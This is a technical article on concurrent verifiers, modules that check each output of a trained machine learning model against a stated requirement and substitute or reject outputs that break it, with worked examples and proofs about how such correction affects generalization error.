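# Concurrent verifiers that check and correct machine learning outputs

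## What a concurrent verifier is and how it handles one prediction

A concurrent verifier is a separate module that checks every output of a trained machine learning model against a stated requirement before the output is used. It lets through outputs that meet the requirement, and for any other output it either substitutes an allowed one or gives no answer. The verifier does not change the model. An online shop might use a verifier to keep its recommendation system from offering alcohol to minors. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system might use one to block the message "clear of conflict" while another aircraft approaches head-on.

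Nishino, Nakamura and Yasuda named the module and gave the first general analysis of its effect on accuracy in *Generalization Analysis on Learning with a Concurrent Verifier* (2022). The mechanism is older. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues built a check-and-correct layer for neural network classifiers in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021), and designers of automatic controllers had already used similar devices, called shields.

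Concurrent verifiers are needed because a model learns from examples, and the examples can fail to teach it a rule. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, trained models to predict where an earthquake makes the ground slide sideways, using 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. One of them, a large collection of decision trees, reached 82.5% accuracy but broke all four physical rules Kumar had written down. One rule was that the model should not predict sliding at a site with weak shaking that is far from any river bank or similar drop. Only four sites in the data fell under that rule, so the model could break it with almost no loss of accuracy.

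### Terms from learning theory

X is the set of possible inputs and Y is the set of possible outputs. A model, also called a hypothesis in learning theory, is a function h that assigns an output h(x) to each input x. In classification, Y consists of K classes, numbered 1 to K. A learning algorithm uses a training sample of input-output pairs to pick one model from a hypothesis class H, the set of models it can choose from. For a neural network of fixed design, H contains one model for every possible setting of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

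A loss function scores each prediction against the true answer. The simplest, the 0-1 loss, is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. The average loss over the training sample is the empirical error. The generalization error, L_D(h), is what matters in use. It is the expected loss on a new example from D, the probability distribution that produced the training data. Under the 0-1 loss, it is the probability of a wrong answer.

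A distribution is realizable when some model in H makes no errors on it. Suppose the input x is a number from 0 to 10 and H contains only threshold rules, which answer 1 if x exceeds t and 0 otherwise. If the true answer is 1 exactly when x exceeds 6, the rule with t = 6 makes no errors, so the distribution is realizable. If the true answer is 1 only when x is between 4 and 6, every threshold rule makes errors, so the distribution is not realizable. Realizability also fails when identical inputs sometimes have different true answers, since no function can match both.

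The proofs about verifiers also use the term agnostic PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct"). A class is agnostic PAC-learnable when some learning algorithm, given enough examples, can come within any chosen margin ε of the lowest generalization error in the class, with any chosen probability below 1. If the distribution is realizable, that lowest error is zero, so the algorithm's error is at most ε. Nishino and colleagues use "PAC-learnable" alone for this realizable case.

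### The requirement and the corrected model

Nishino and colleagues assume that it is possible to judge whether any given input-output pair is acceptable. They also assume that an accurate model already exists, although its outputs are not guaranteed to always be acceptable. Because this model is already accurate, they add a module to it instead of building a new one.

The requirement is a function c(x, y) that returns 1 if output y is allowed for input x and 0 otherwise. A set of simple rules can define this function, such as "if x is greater than 0, then y must not be 0". Leino and colleagues write each rule as a condition on the input followed by a condition on the output. Their running example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose neural networks score five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Under one of its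 rules, "clear of conflict" must not have the top score when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The condition on the input is a few numerical ranges for distance, angles and speeds, which a computer can check immediately.

A verifier that judges one input-output pair at a time cannot check some rules. For example, Kumar also required that stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk, which can only be checked by comparing the model's outputs for two different inputs. Nishino and colleagues get around this problem in one important case, robustness, where a tiny change in the input should not change the answer. They fix a set of sample inputs in advance and require that any input close to a sample receive the same answer as the sample. Because the samples' answers are stored, the verifier can again check one pair at a time. This protects only inputs close to a sample,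 so they suggest adding more samples, which is easy because the samples need no labels.

The verifier and the model together form a new function, the corrected model h_c:

h_c(x) = h(x), if c(x, h(x)) = 1

h_c(x) = y_c, if c(x, h(x)) = 0

Here y_c is an allowed output (c(x, y_c) = 1) that the verifier picks by a fixed repair rule. Because the rule is fixed, the same input always gives the same output. The corrected model is therefore an ordinary model with its own generalization error, and the usual tools of learning theory apply to it.

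Correcting every model in H gives a second class, H_c, which may include models that are not in H. For example, H might be the set of threshold rules, such as "answer 1 if x exceeds 3", and the requirement might forbid the answer 1 when x exceeds 8. Correcting that rule gives a model that answers 1 only when x is between 3 and 8, which no threshold rule does.

### When no output is allowed

The definition of h_c requires every input to have at least one allowed output. If c returned 0 for every y at some x, the repair rule would have nothing to pick from. Nishino and colleagues at first assume this doesn't happen, but it is easy to write a requirement that violates the assumption. For example, if an input lies close to two samples to which the model gives different answers, the robustness rule requires both answers at once. Leino and colleagues give a simpler example with two rules: class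 1 must outscore class 0 whenever x is at most 0.5, and class 0 must outscore class 1 whenever x is at least 0.5. These rules contradict each other only when x is exactly 0.5.

Rejection handles inputs for which every real output fails the check. The designer adds "no answer" as a possible result, and the verifier returns it for these inputs. Leino and colleagues require the corrected network to give an allowed output wherever one exists and let it abstain only where none does. Without the restriction on abstaining, a module that rejected everything would count as perfectly safe.

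An operator can also reject any prediction that fails a check. This may be harmless in a web shop, where a rejected prediction just leaves an empty slot on the page. Leino and colleagues rule it out for ACAS Xu, because a pilotless aircraft in flight needs some advice and cannot stop the computation.

### One prediction, step by step

Suppose a recommender scores four items for a user at 0.05, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.15, and the requirement forbids item 3 for this user. The model chooses item 3 because it has the highest score. The verifier evaluates c(x, 3) and gets 0, so it cannot accept that choice.

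| Response | Result | What the verifier needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-numbered allowed item | Item 1 | The chosen item only |
| Best-scoring allowed item | Item 2 | The scores, or at least their order |
| Reject | No recommendation | The chosen item only |

Nishino and colleagues call both repair rules reasonable, and all three responses satisfy the requirement equally well, but they differ greatly in quality. If the scores are the probabilities that the user would pick each item, the base model (the model without its verifier) is right half the time. After correction, item 2 is right 30% of the time and item 1 only 5%, because the lowest-number rule happens to choose the item that the model rated worst. If the requirement instead reflects a fact about the user, so that item 3 could never have been the right answer, the other three scores double, and item 2 is right 60% of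 the time and item 1 10%. The general limit on how much correction can raise a model's error has to be proved, and it depends largely on whether the requirement ever forbids the true answer.

An equivalent form of the best-score rule is often easier to program. The verifier replaces the score of every forbidden output with a number lower than any actual score, such as −1 here, and then picks the output with the highest score. The scores become 0.05, 0.30, −1 and 0.15, so the verifier picks item 2.

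Nishino and colleagues describe the concurrent verifier as model-agnostic, meaning that it works with any kind of model, but the table suggests that this is a matter of degree. A verifier with the lowest-number rule can work with a remote service that returns only a single label. The best-score rule needs the model's scores, which the owner of a closed service may not provide. The correction layer of Leino and colleagues also needs the full list of scores, though not access to the inside of the network. It keeps the network's top class if at least one allowed ordering of the classes puts that class first, and it changes as little of the remaining order as it can. Training a model with its verifier in place requires still more access, because someone must be able to adjust the weights.

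### What the check costs

For K classes, the verifier evaluates c at most K times per prediction, and the model runs only once. The verifier first checks the model's own answer. If that fails, it checks the other K − 1 classes in the order set by the repair rule and stops at the first one that passes. In the recommender example, both repair rules stop after two evaluations.

This bound counts evaluations but leaves out how long each one takes. Looking up a customer's age takes almost no time, whereas checking a requirement with a logic solver may take longer. The bound is also of little use when the output has many parts. A 20-word caption from a vocabulary of 10,000 words is one of 10^80 possible outputs, too many for any verifier to try one by one. Nishino and colleagues give no fixed count for such structured outputs. The amount of computation depends on the model and the kind of requirement,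 and adding a constraint can make an easy search for the best output intractable.

Leino and colleagues met the same problem on a smaller scale, since their rules concern the order of all the classes. Deciding whether any ordering satisfies an arbitrary set of such rules is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They nevertheless expect hard cases to be rare in practice, and their layer added less than a millisecond per prediction on the networks they tried. That overhead depends on the rules and the number of classes, not on the size of the network, so it takes up a smaller share of the prediction time in a larger model.

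### Checking one pair and proving a property of the whole network

In this field, "verification" usually means proving before deployment that a network satisfies a requirement, c(x, h(x)) = 1, for every input x in some region, which usually contains infinitely many inputs. A concurrent verifier has the less ambitious task of evaluating c(x, h(x)) for the current input.

The difference in difficulty is large. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies networks built from ReLU units, a common type that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. For these networks, proving that the outputs stay within given bounds for a whole region of inputs is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once somebody has found the offending input, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can prove the absence of violations in every case.

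In the annual competition for neural network verification tools, each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must either prove the property or produce a counterexample. A typical task covers only inputs close to a single image. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), still call neural network verification an open problem.

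A proof about a network may also fail to hold once the network is deployed. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that standard tools prove statements about exact arithmetic, while a deployed network computes with rounded numbers, in an order that depends on the hardware. They built networks that detect such features of their environment and change their behaviour in response, and every verification tool they tested was vulnerable. A concurrent verifier avoids this problem because it checks the output that the deployed machine produced.

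Where a proof is possible, it has the advantages of coming before deployment, adding nothing to the running time and never overriding the model. But it does not fix a model that fails. Kumar used a solver to find violations, constrained the models to prevent them, retrained the models and checked again. The most constrained model fell to 67.2% accuracy and still narrowly broke one of the four rules. None of the 33 variants followed all four rules with accuracy above 80%. A verifier could enforce three of the rules on the original model, because each one forbids the prediction "sliding" under stated conditions and the verifier can output "no sliding" instead. The fourth rule, about stronger shaking, would still need one of the other methods.

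### Other routes to compliance

The most familiar alternative is to penalize violations during training. The developer adds a term to the loss that grows when the model breaks the requirement, so the learning algorithm trades off violations against errors. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) observes that penalties reduce violations but cannot guarantee that none remain. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encouraging compliance from enforcing it. Later proofs compare the two approaches in detail.

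Another route is to design the network so that it cannot break the rule. *CAffNet* (2026) does this for linear inequalities on the outputs, including inequalities that change with the input. *Pinet* (2025) adds to the end of any network a layer that projects the raw output onto the allowed set, which roughly means moving it to the nearest allowed point. *HardNet++* (2026) extends projection to nonlinear constraints by making repeated small corrections. It guarantees that violations become as small as one likes, which is slightly weaker than guaranteeing none.

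These designs closely resemble a concurrent verifier. A projection layer is in effect a verifier that replaces a disallowed output with the nearest allowed point, for outputs that are lists of numbers rather than classes. The main difference is that designers add the layer before training the network. PiShield, the software package of Stoian and colleagues, lets users either build the same layer into the network for training or apply it to the predictions of a finished model.

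The remaining option is to repair the weights of a trained model. *WARP* (2026) searches for the smallest change to one layer of a language-processing network that corrects a chosen set of wrong predictions while preserving another chosen set. Its guarantee covers each repaired example, whereas a concurrent verifier's guarantee covers every input it receives. Wurm gives a reason to expect repair to be hard in general. When the weights are the unknowns, they multiply the signals that pass through the network, so the problem can no longer be expressed in the linear arithmetic that proofs about fixed networks rely on. Leino and colleagues add that changing the weights can reduce accuracy on inputs to which the rule doesn't apply.

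These routes also differ in what a developer must do when the rule changes. PiShield reads its requirements from a text file with one rule per line. In the package's example, a network labels traffic lights in images from a car, and one rule is that a light cannot be red and yellow at once. British traffic lights show both colors together before they turn green, so a developer who brings the system to Britain deletes that line and doesn't change the network. A network that learned the rule through a penalty must be retrained, and a repaired network must be repaired again. A projection layer's constraint is easy to replace, but the network beneath it learned to work with the old constraint and needs more training to adapt to the new one.

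Building the rule into the network is often not an option. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) notes that such designs require retraining the network and access to its parameters. For a supplier's closed system, or a model too expensive to train twice, checking the outputs may be the only option. Nishino, Nakamura and Yasuda (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Introducing Constraints at Inference Time on Generalization Error*, also consider the saving in training the main advantage of adding constraints at inference time, although they find that the effect on error depends on the loss function.

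### An allowed output can still be wrong

A concurrent verifier guarantees only that c(x, h_c(x)) = 1 whenever an allowed output exists. Most requirements rule out a few bad outputs but don't rank the rest. For example, the ACAS Xu rule excludes "clear of conflict" when an aircraft approaches head-on, but it allows all four turns, including those in the wrong direction. The choice among the four depends on what the network learned, so in practice the verifier relies on the assumption that an accurate base model already exists.

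The guarantee also holds only relative to the information c receives. If the shop's records list a fifteen-year-old as old enough to buy wine, the verifier will approve the sale even though it has applied its rule correctly. Marra and colleagues make the same point about shields, whose guarantees rest on assumptions about perception and the environment. They add that a formal rule protects people only to the extent that it captures what its writers meant.

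## Proofs about adding a verifier to a finished model

The simplest way to use a concurrent verifier is to train a model in the ordinary way and add the verifier afterwards, which Nishino and colleagues call inference-time verification. They have in mind pre-trained models that people use for many different purposes, and models that are hard to replace and stay in service while the requirements change. In both cases the developer doesn't know the requirement during training, so the model's accuracy comes only from the examples. The verifier then overrides some of the model's answers, some of which may have been right.

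### How much error a correction can add

For the 0-1 loss, a short argument limits the damage. Take a new input x with true answer y. If the model's output h(x) meets the requirement, nothing changes. If it fails, the replacement has one of three results:

- The model was wrong and the replacement is right, so the correction removes an error.
- The model was wrong and the replacement is wrong too, which makes no difference under the 0-1 loss.
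- The model was right and the replacement is wrong, so the correction adds an error.

When a correction adds an error, h(x) was the true answer y, and the verifier replaced it because c(x, h(x)) = 0. It follows that c(x, y) = 0, which means that the requirement forbids the truth. The probability that this happens for a new example is the noise rate of the requirement, η. Corrections can add errors only on these examples, so

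L_D(h_c) ≤ L_D(h) + η

Nishino and colleagues prove an inequality of this kind as a step in a longer proof, assuming that some model in the class makes no errors on the data. The inequality holds without that assumption, for any fixed model, any distribution and any repair rule. It also holds for a verifier that rejects outputs, if a rejection counts as an error.

The same cases show that the error of h_c equals exactly the error of h, plus the share of answers that the verifier changes from right to wrong, minus the share that it changes from wrong to right. In the earlier recommender example, the user picks the forbidden item half the time, so the noise rate for that user is 50%. The verifier makes all of the base model's right answers wrong, which alone would raise the error from 50% to 100%. The best-score repair rule then lowers the error by 30 points, to 70%, while the lowest-number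 rule lowers it by only 5, to 95%. The repair rule affects only how many wrong answers the verifier corrects, not how many right answers it makes wrong.

Any model that obeys the requirement has an error of at least η, because every allowed output is wrong where the requirement forbids the correct one. The error of a corrected model therefore lies between η and L_D(h) + η.

A developer can estimate η without a model by counting the labelled examples whose recorded answer breaks the requirement. If the requirement consists of several rules, its noise rate is at most the sum of the rules' noise rates. In Kumar's earthquake data, only four of the 7,291 sites fell under the rule about weak shaking far from any drop. Even if the ground had slid at all four, the noise rate in those data would be less than 0.06%. A verifier could therefore enforce the rule with almost no loss of accuracy on data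 of this kind.

The violation rate, which is how often the base model's output breaks the requirement, sets a second limit on how much correction can raise error. The verifier changes only the outputs that break the requirement, so if that happens on 1% of inputs, correction cannot raise the model's error by more than 1 percentage point, even if the noise rate is far higher. Estimating the violation rate requires only typical inputs, without labels.

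Both limits are averages over the distribution D, so they do not show whether harm is concentrated in one group. Suppose a requirement has a noise rate of 2% and all of the noise falls on one small group of users, for whom the requirement forbids every true answer. The overall error rises by at most 2 percentage points, but the corrected model is always wrong for that group. The limits also do not cover a deployment whose inputs come from a different distribution, where the noise rate and the violation rate may both be different.

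The 0-1 loss matters to the argument because, unlike other losses, it makes all wrong answers equally bad. Suppose a model labels each of three words in a sentence as a noun, verb or adjective, and the loss is the share of labels that are wrong. The model gets two labels right and one wrong, for a loss of 1/3, and the verifier finds that this combination breaks a rule of grammar. A crude repair rule might substitute an allowed combination in which all three labels are wrong, raising the loss to 1, even though the correct labels also satisfy the requirement.

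### When the base model has almost no errors

The elementary bound compares the corrected model with the base model. This comparison isn't always fair, because some of the base model's accuracy may come from outputs that the requirement forbids. Nishino and colleagues instead compare the corrected model with the best model in H_c, which is the best result possible from correcting a model in the class.

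Their Theorem 5.1 concerns realizable distributions. If training has produced a model h with an error of at most ε, then for any requirement c,

L_D(h_c) ≤ (lowest error in H_c) + ε

The proof has four steps.

1. Let f be a model in H that makes no errors. Its output f(x) is then the true answer, so the noise rate η is the probability that c(x, f(x)) = 0.
2. Correct f. The result, f_c, differs from f only where the requirement forbids the truth, and it is wrong in exactly those places. Its error is therefore η.
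3. Every model in H_c obeys the requirement, so every one of them is wrong in those places too. None can have an error below η, which makes f_c the best model in H_c.
4. By the elementary bound, the error of h_c is at most ε + η. Since η is the lowest error in H_c, h_c is within ε of the best.

For example, if the base model has an error of 3% and the requirement has a noise rate of 2%, the corrected model's error is between 2% and 5%. It is 5% if the base model was right everywhere the requirement forbids the correct output and the verifier fixes none of the model's mistakes. It is 2% if the verifier fixes every mistake it can, leaving errors only where the requirement forbids the correct output.

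Nishino and colleagues prove that the increase in error is at most the error of f_c, although they write in their discussion of the theorem that it is "always larger than" that error. The error may not increase at all, since the verifier can correct more answers than it makes wrong.

The theorem is useful for models already in service because it holds for any requirement. Chance matters only in training, where an unlucky sample may produce a bad model. Once a model has an error of at most ε, the inequality holds for all requirements at once, including any that someone writes later after studying the model's outputs. An operator can therefore change the requirements without a new proof.

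Because the theorem compares the corrected model with the best model in H_c, it guarantees little about absolute accuracy. If a badly written requirement forbids the truth 40% of the time, the best model in H_c has an error of 40%. The model with 3% error could then end up at 43%, and the theorem would still hold. The corrected model keeps the base model's guarantee of an error no higher than ε only when the requirement never forbids the truth.

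Nishino and colleagues state Theorem 5.1 for "PAC-learnable" classes, but their 2022 paper includes realizability in the definition of that term. The theorem therefore covers threshold rules only on data that one of the rules fits perfectly. PAC-learnability is usually a property of the class alone, which requires that some algorithm succeed on every realizable distribution. Reading the theorem with that definition would wrongly suggest that it covers threshold rules on any data.

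Nishino's final report to the project's Japanese funder, *誤りがないことを保証する検証器つき機械学習の研究*, describes PAC-learnability in the paper's sense as a strong condition that real tasks often fail to meet. An image classification task fails to meet it if a single blurred photograph could show either of two animals.

A weaker guarantee holds without realizability, because the upper and lower limits on the error of a corrected model apply to every distribution. Since h_c has an error of at most L_D(h) + η and no model in H_c has an error below η, the error of h_c exceeds that of the best model in H_c by at most L_D(h), the base model's error. If the base model has 3% error, the corrected model is therefore within 3 percentage points of the best. If the distribution is realizable, the developer can make this gap as small as they like, because more training examples can bring the base error close to zero. Otherwise,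 the base error may stay at 9% however much data the developer collects, and the results so far don't rule out a gap of 9 points.

### How ordinary training can miss the best model to correct

A gap that large can occur. Suppose the task has two labels and the hypothesis class contains only two models, A and B. A gives the wrong label on 10% of inputs, B gives the wrong label on a separate 9%, and both are right on the remaining 81%. The requirement forbids only A's mistakes, so c(x, y) = 0 exactly when A mislabels x and y is the label A gives it.

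| Model | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0% |
| B | 9% | 9% |

With two labels, forbidding A's wrong label leaves only the right one, so the verifier corrects every mistake A makes. B already gives the right label on those inputs, so the verifier never intervenes and B's mistakes elsewhere remain. A developer who trains without the requirement and adds the verifier afterwards picks B, because its 9% error rate is lower than A's 10%. Training with the verifier in place would select A, because A's error rate would be 0% and B's would still be 9%.

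The verifier did not make B worse. The requirement in this example never forbids the correct output, so its noise rate is zero and, by the elementary bound, correction cannot increase any model's error. B was also the right choice given the information available during training. However, A's mistakes happened to be ones that a verifier could repair, and the developer had already discarded A.

Theorem 5.2 of Nishino and colleagues generalizes this. Without realizability, a trained model can be within ε of the best model in H while its corrected version is more than ε from the best in H_c. In the example, B is the best model in H, so it is within any ε of the best. After correction, it is 9 points behind A, which proves the theorem for every ε below 9%.

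The proof in the 2022 paper uses a more extreme version of the example, in which the two error regions fill the whole input space and exactly one of the two models is wrong on each input. Their error rates therefore add up to 100%, and since the proof also needs the rates to be close together, each model is wrong about half the time. On a task with two labels, that is no better than tossing a coin. Fairly accurate models have the same problem, as the version with error rates of 10% and 9% shows. The proof is valid, but on its own it could give the impression that only useless models are affected.

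A simple rule can have the same effect as a requirement that lists one model's mistakes, which may seem contrived. The earlier threshold rules provide an example when all values of x from 0 to 10 are equally likely and the true answer is 1 only when x is between 4 and 6. The threshold t = 4 is wrong for every x above 6, an error of 40%. The best choice is t = 10, which never answers 1 and is wrong only between 4 and 6, an error of 20%. Ordinary training with enough data will therefore settle at or near t = 10.

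We now add the requirement that the answer must not be 1 when x exceeds 6. The data always meet this requirement, so its noise rate is zero. Correcting the rule with t = 4 gives a model that answers 1 only between 4 and 6 and makes no errors. Correcting the rule with t = 10 changes nothing, so its error stays at 20%. Before correction, the rule with t = 4 had twice the error of the one that ordinary training chose, so a developer comparing the base models would have had no reason to keep it.

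In both examples, the gap equals the chosen model's base error, which is 9% in one and 20% in the other. This is the largest gap the two limits allow, so no proof can improve on that guarantee without further assumptions.

Nishino and colleagues conclude that methods which apply constraints only at inference time, such as those that force given keywords into image captions and translations, may fail to select the best model. Nishino extends the point to large language models, suggesting that if PAC-learnability fails for constrained text generation, using the requirement in training may improve accuracy. Theorem 5.2 proves only that bad cases exist, so experiments are needed to determine how often they occur and how large the gap usually is.

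### Data in which the true answer varies

Theorem 5.2 also covers distributions in which the same input can have different true answers. On such data, a requirement has a noise rate above zero if it forbids any answer with a real chance of being true. Nishino and colleagues therefore use a weaker form of consistency. The Bayes optimal predictor gives the most probable answer to each input, and no function has a lower 0-1 error. A requirement is consistent with this predictor if it never forbids that answer. Nishino and colleagues state that inference-time verification can miss the best model even when the requirement is consistent in this sense.

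The noise rate can greatly overstate how much such a requirement raises a model's error. Suppose the true answer to a certain kind of input is 1 with probability 70% and 0 with probability 30%, and the requirement forbids the answer 0. Its noise rate on these inputs is 30%, so the elementary bound allows error to rise by up to 30 percentage points. But a model that answers 1 already satisfies the requirement, so its error stays at 30%. A model that answers 0 has to switch to 1, which lowers its error from 70% to 30%. With two labels, a requirement that always allows the more probable one never raises a model's error.

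With three labels, a correction can increase the error. For example, the labels might have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the model might choose the second when a requirement allows only the first and third. A poor repair rule could then pick the third, raising the error from 70% to 90%. A verifier that uses the model's scores avoids this mistake only if the scores rank the allowed labels correctly, which depends on how the developer trained the model.

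### The loss function used in training

The 0-1 loss is hard to use in training because a small adjustment to the weights usually doesn't change it. A common substitute is the softmax cross-entropy loss. The softmax function turns the model's scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. The loss on an example is 0.69 if the model gives the true answer a probability of 50%, and 3.0 if it gives it 5%.

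In 2024 Nishino and colleagues asked whether the choice of loss function matters when requirements are imposed only at inference time. They studied the relative error, which they define as the difference between a model's generalization error and that of an ideal model. Once the verifier is added, the ideal model is the best one that satisfies the requirement. A loss function preserves the relative error if correction never increases this difference. For multi-class classification, they proved that a class of loss functions, including softmax cross-entropy, has this property and that some other loss functions do not.

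The recommender example shows why the loss function could make a difference. Suppose the user picks items 1 to 4 with probabilities 5%, 30%, 50% and 15%. One model predicts exactly these probabilities. A second model swaps items 1 and 2, predicting 30%, 5%, 50% and 15%. Both recommend item 3 and are right half the time, which is the best any model can do, so they are equally good by the 0-1 loss.

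Then a requirement forbids item 3. Under the best-score repair rule, the first model switches to item 2 and has an error of 70%, the lowest the requirement allows. The second switches to item 1 and has an error of 95%. Its gap to the best possible model grows from zero to 25 points, so the 0-1 loss does not preserve the relative error.

The cross-entropy loss distinguishes the two models even before the verifier acts. It depends on the probability given to whichever item the user picks, so the second model's mistake about items 1 and 2 raises its loss even while item 3 is its first choice. Its average loss is 0.45 higher than the first model's. The verifier then removes item 3, to which both models gave a probability of 50%, and rescales the other probabilities in the same proportion for both, so the difference between their losses is still 0.45. A developer who trains with cross-entropy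 therefore has a reason to prefer the first model before anyone has thought of the requirement. This advantage depends on a repair rule that uses the scores, since both models would recommend item 1 under the lowest-number rule.

The positive result for cross-entropy is consistent with Theorem 5.2, as the example of models A and B shows. Suppose each model gives the true label a probability of 10% where it errs and nearly 100% elsewhere. The average cross-entropy loss is then about 0.23 for A and 0.21 for B, so training with cross-entropy still picks B. After correction, A's loss is nearly zero and B's is still 0.21, so B, the best model in H, now has a much higher loss than the best model in H_c. If "ideal" meant the best model in H_c, cross-entropy would fail to preserve the gap in this case.

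If the ideal is instead the best of all possible models, whether or not it is in the class, the gap doesn't grow. A perfect model would have zero loss both before and after the requirement was added, so B's loss is 0.21 higher each time. The 2024 result is therefore most reassuring when the hypothesis class is rich and training has come close to the ideal, as may happen with a large network and plenty of data. With a narrow class such as the threshold rules, the trained model can be far from the ideal to begin with, and preserving a large gap is of little use.

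*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) proves bounds on how far a model's 0-1 error, its rate of wrong answers, can exceed the lowest in its hypothesis class, given how far its cross-entropy loss exceeds the lowest in that class. A model that is nearly optimal in cross-entropy is therefore nearly optimal in 0-1 error too. To use such a bound after correction, one would have to show that it also holds for the corrected models.

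According to Nishino, the 2024 result can help decide whether to train a model with the verifier in place or add the verifier afterwards. If the loss function preserves the relative error, a model that was close to the ideal before correction stays close to it afterwards, so retraining would improve it little. The model's actual error can still rise, because the ideal model's error may rise too. In the recommender example, the model with the correct probabilities is as good as possible both before and after the requirement is added, yet its error rises from 50% to 70%. Retraining could not lower this error, since no recommendation that obeys the requirement is right more than 30% of the time.

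## Proofs about training with the verifier in place

A developer who knows the requirement before training can include the verifier in training. The learning algorithm then evaluates each model in H by the errors that remain after correction, which amounts to choosing a model from H_c. Nishino and colleagues call this learning-time verification. In the earlier example with two models, the algorithm picks A instead of B.

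A more varied class of models is more prone to overfitting, because it is more likely to contain a model that matches the training sample by luck and does badly on new examples. H_c might be more varied than H, since it can include models that H lacks, as with the threshold rules. A requirement with thousands of exceptions would produce far more irregular models. Nishino and colleagues prove that several standard limits on overfitting still hold for H_c.

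### Margins and random signs

The proof uses scores instead of final answers, so h(x, y) is now the score a model gives to output y. The verifier applies the best-score rule by lowering the score of each forbidden output to −M, where M is larger than the absolute value of any score a model in the class can give. Nishino and colleagues state a weaker condition, that M must exceed the absolute value of the highest score, which isn't quite enough. If scores run from −10 to 1, M = 2 meets their condition, but a forbidden output at −2 would still outscore an allowed one at −10.

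The margin of a prediction is the score of the true answer minus the highest score among the other outputs. If the user in the recommender example picks item 3, the base model's margin is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. If the user picks item 2, the margin is −0.20, and the negative sign means the model's answer is wrong. The margin loss is 1 when the margin is zero or less, falls in a straight line as the margin increases, and reaches 0 when the margin is a chosen value ρ or more. With ρ = 0.4, a margin of 0.20 has a loss of 0.5. The margin loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so a model with a low margin loss also has a low rate of wrong answers.

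Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit noise. Toss a coin for each training example to give it a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the function in the class whose values best match the signs. The signs carry no information, so any match is luck. For a class G and a sample S of m examples z_1 to z_m, with random signs σ_1 to σ_m, the complexity is

R_S(G) = E[ max over g in G of (1/m) Σ σ_i g(z_i) ]

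The average E is over the coin tosses, and R_m(G) is the average of R_S(G) over samples of size m. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 matches the signs perfectly and has a complexity of 1. A class with two functions, one always +1 and the other always −1, can only match the majority of the signs, so its complexity is about 0.08 with 100 examples. A class with a single function has a complexity of zero, because there is nothing to choose and the random signs cancel out on average.

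### Why correction adds no complexity

The key step is to write the verifier as one fixed function.

1. Let b(x, y) be M where the requirement allows the output and −M where it forbids it.
2. The corrected score is the smaller of h(x, y) and b(x, y). Where the output is allowed, b is above every score, so h remains. Where it is forbidden, b is below every score, so −M replaces h.
3. If we take minimums of functions from two classes, the complexity of the result is at most the sum of the two complexities. This follows from the identity min(h, b) = (h + b − |h − b|)/2 and the fact that taking absolute values cannot raise complexity.
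4. The second class here contains only b, so its complexity is zero.

Therefore R_S(H_c) ≤ R_S(H). A requirement with thousands of exceptions may make b very irregular, but this gives the learning algorithm no extra way to fit noise, because the algorithm cannot adjust b to the sample.

A more direct argument gives the same result. If the requirement forbids the recorded answer to a training example, every corrected model gives that answer the same score, −M. Changing the model then cannot improve the match with that example's random sign, so models can fit noise only on the other examples.

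### The limit on generalization error

Theorem 6.1 of Nishino and colleagues applies this lemma to a standard result for classification with K classes. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every corrected model satisfies

L_D(h_c) ≤ L_S,ρ(h_c) + (4K/ρ) R_m(Π_1(H)) + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

The three terms are:

- The training loss, L_S,ρ(h_c), which is the average margin loss of the corrected model on the training sample.
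- The complexity term. Π_1(H) is the set of functions obtained by taking a model in H and looking at its score for one class at a time. The term uses H, not H_c, and the requirement does not appear in it.
- The confidence term, which covers the chance of an unlucky sample. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is √(2.996/20,000), or about 0.012.

The complexity term is usually much larger than the confidence term. Suppose the recommender computes each of its four scores as a weighted sum of the input's features, with the weights and the features both scaled to length at most 1. The complexity of Π_1(H) is then at most 1/√m, which is 0.01 for 10,000 examples. With ρ = 0.5, the complexity term is (16/0.5) × 0.01 = 0.32, so even a training loss of zero would guarantee only an error below about 33%. With a million examples, the complexity term falls to 0.032.

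For classes whose complexity shrinks in this way, the theorem shows that, with enough data, the model with the lowest training loss after correction comes close to the lowest margin loss in H_c. Verifiers added after training lack this guarantee when the distribution is not realizable.

Unlike the guarantee for verifiers added after training, this one applies only if the developer chooses the requirement before seeing the training sample. Otherwise, the developer could write a requirement that allows only the recorded answer for each training input and any answer for other inputs. The training error would drop to zero, but predictions for new inputs would not improve.

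### Whether a verifier can make learning worse

Nishino and colleagues conclude that adding a verifier "will not degrade" a model's learnability. This is true of the complexity term, but the training loss can rise. If the requirement forbids a training example's recorded answer, every corrected model has a margin loss of 1 on that example. If 200 of 10,000 examples are like this, no model in H_c can have a training loss below 0.02.

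On the other examples, correction leaves the true answer's score unchanged and lowers some of its rivals' scores to −M, so the margin stays the same or grows. The training loss of a corrected model is therefore at most that of the base model plus the share of training examples whose recorded answers are forbidden. If the requirement forbids none of the recorded answers, the limit in Theorem 6.1 is at least as good for each corrected model as the matching limit for its base model. If it forbids 2% of them, the limit can be up to 2 percentage points worse.

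For large neural networks, the theorem may guarantee very little. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) notes that Rademacher complexity typically shrinks with more data only for "small" classes, such as those with finite dimension or bounded weights. A network that can fit any labelling of its training sample has a complexity near the maximum, and the theorem's upper limit on the error is then above 100%. The lemma still holds in that case, but it shows only that this useless limit did not get worse.

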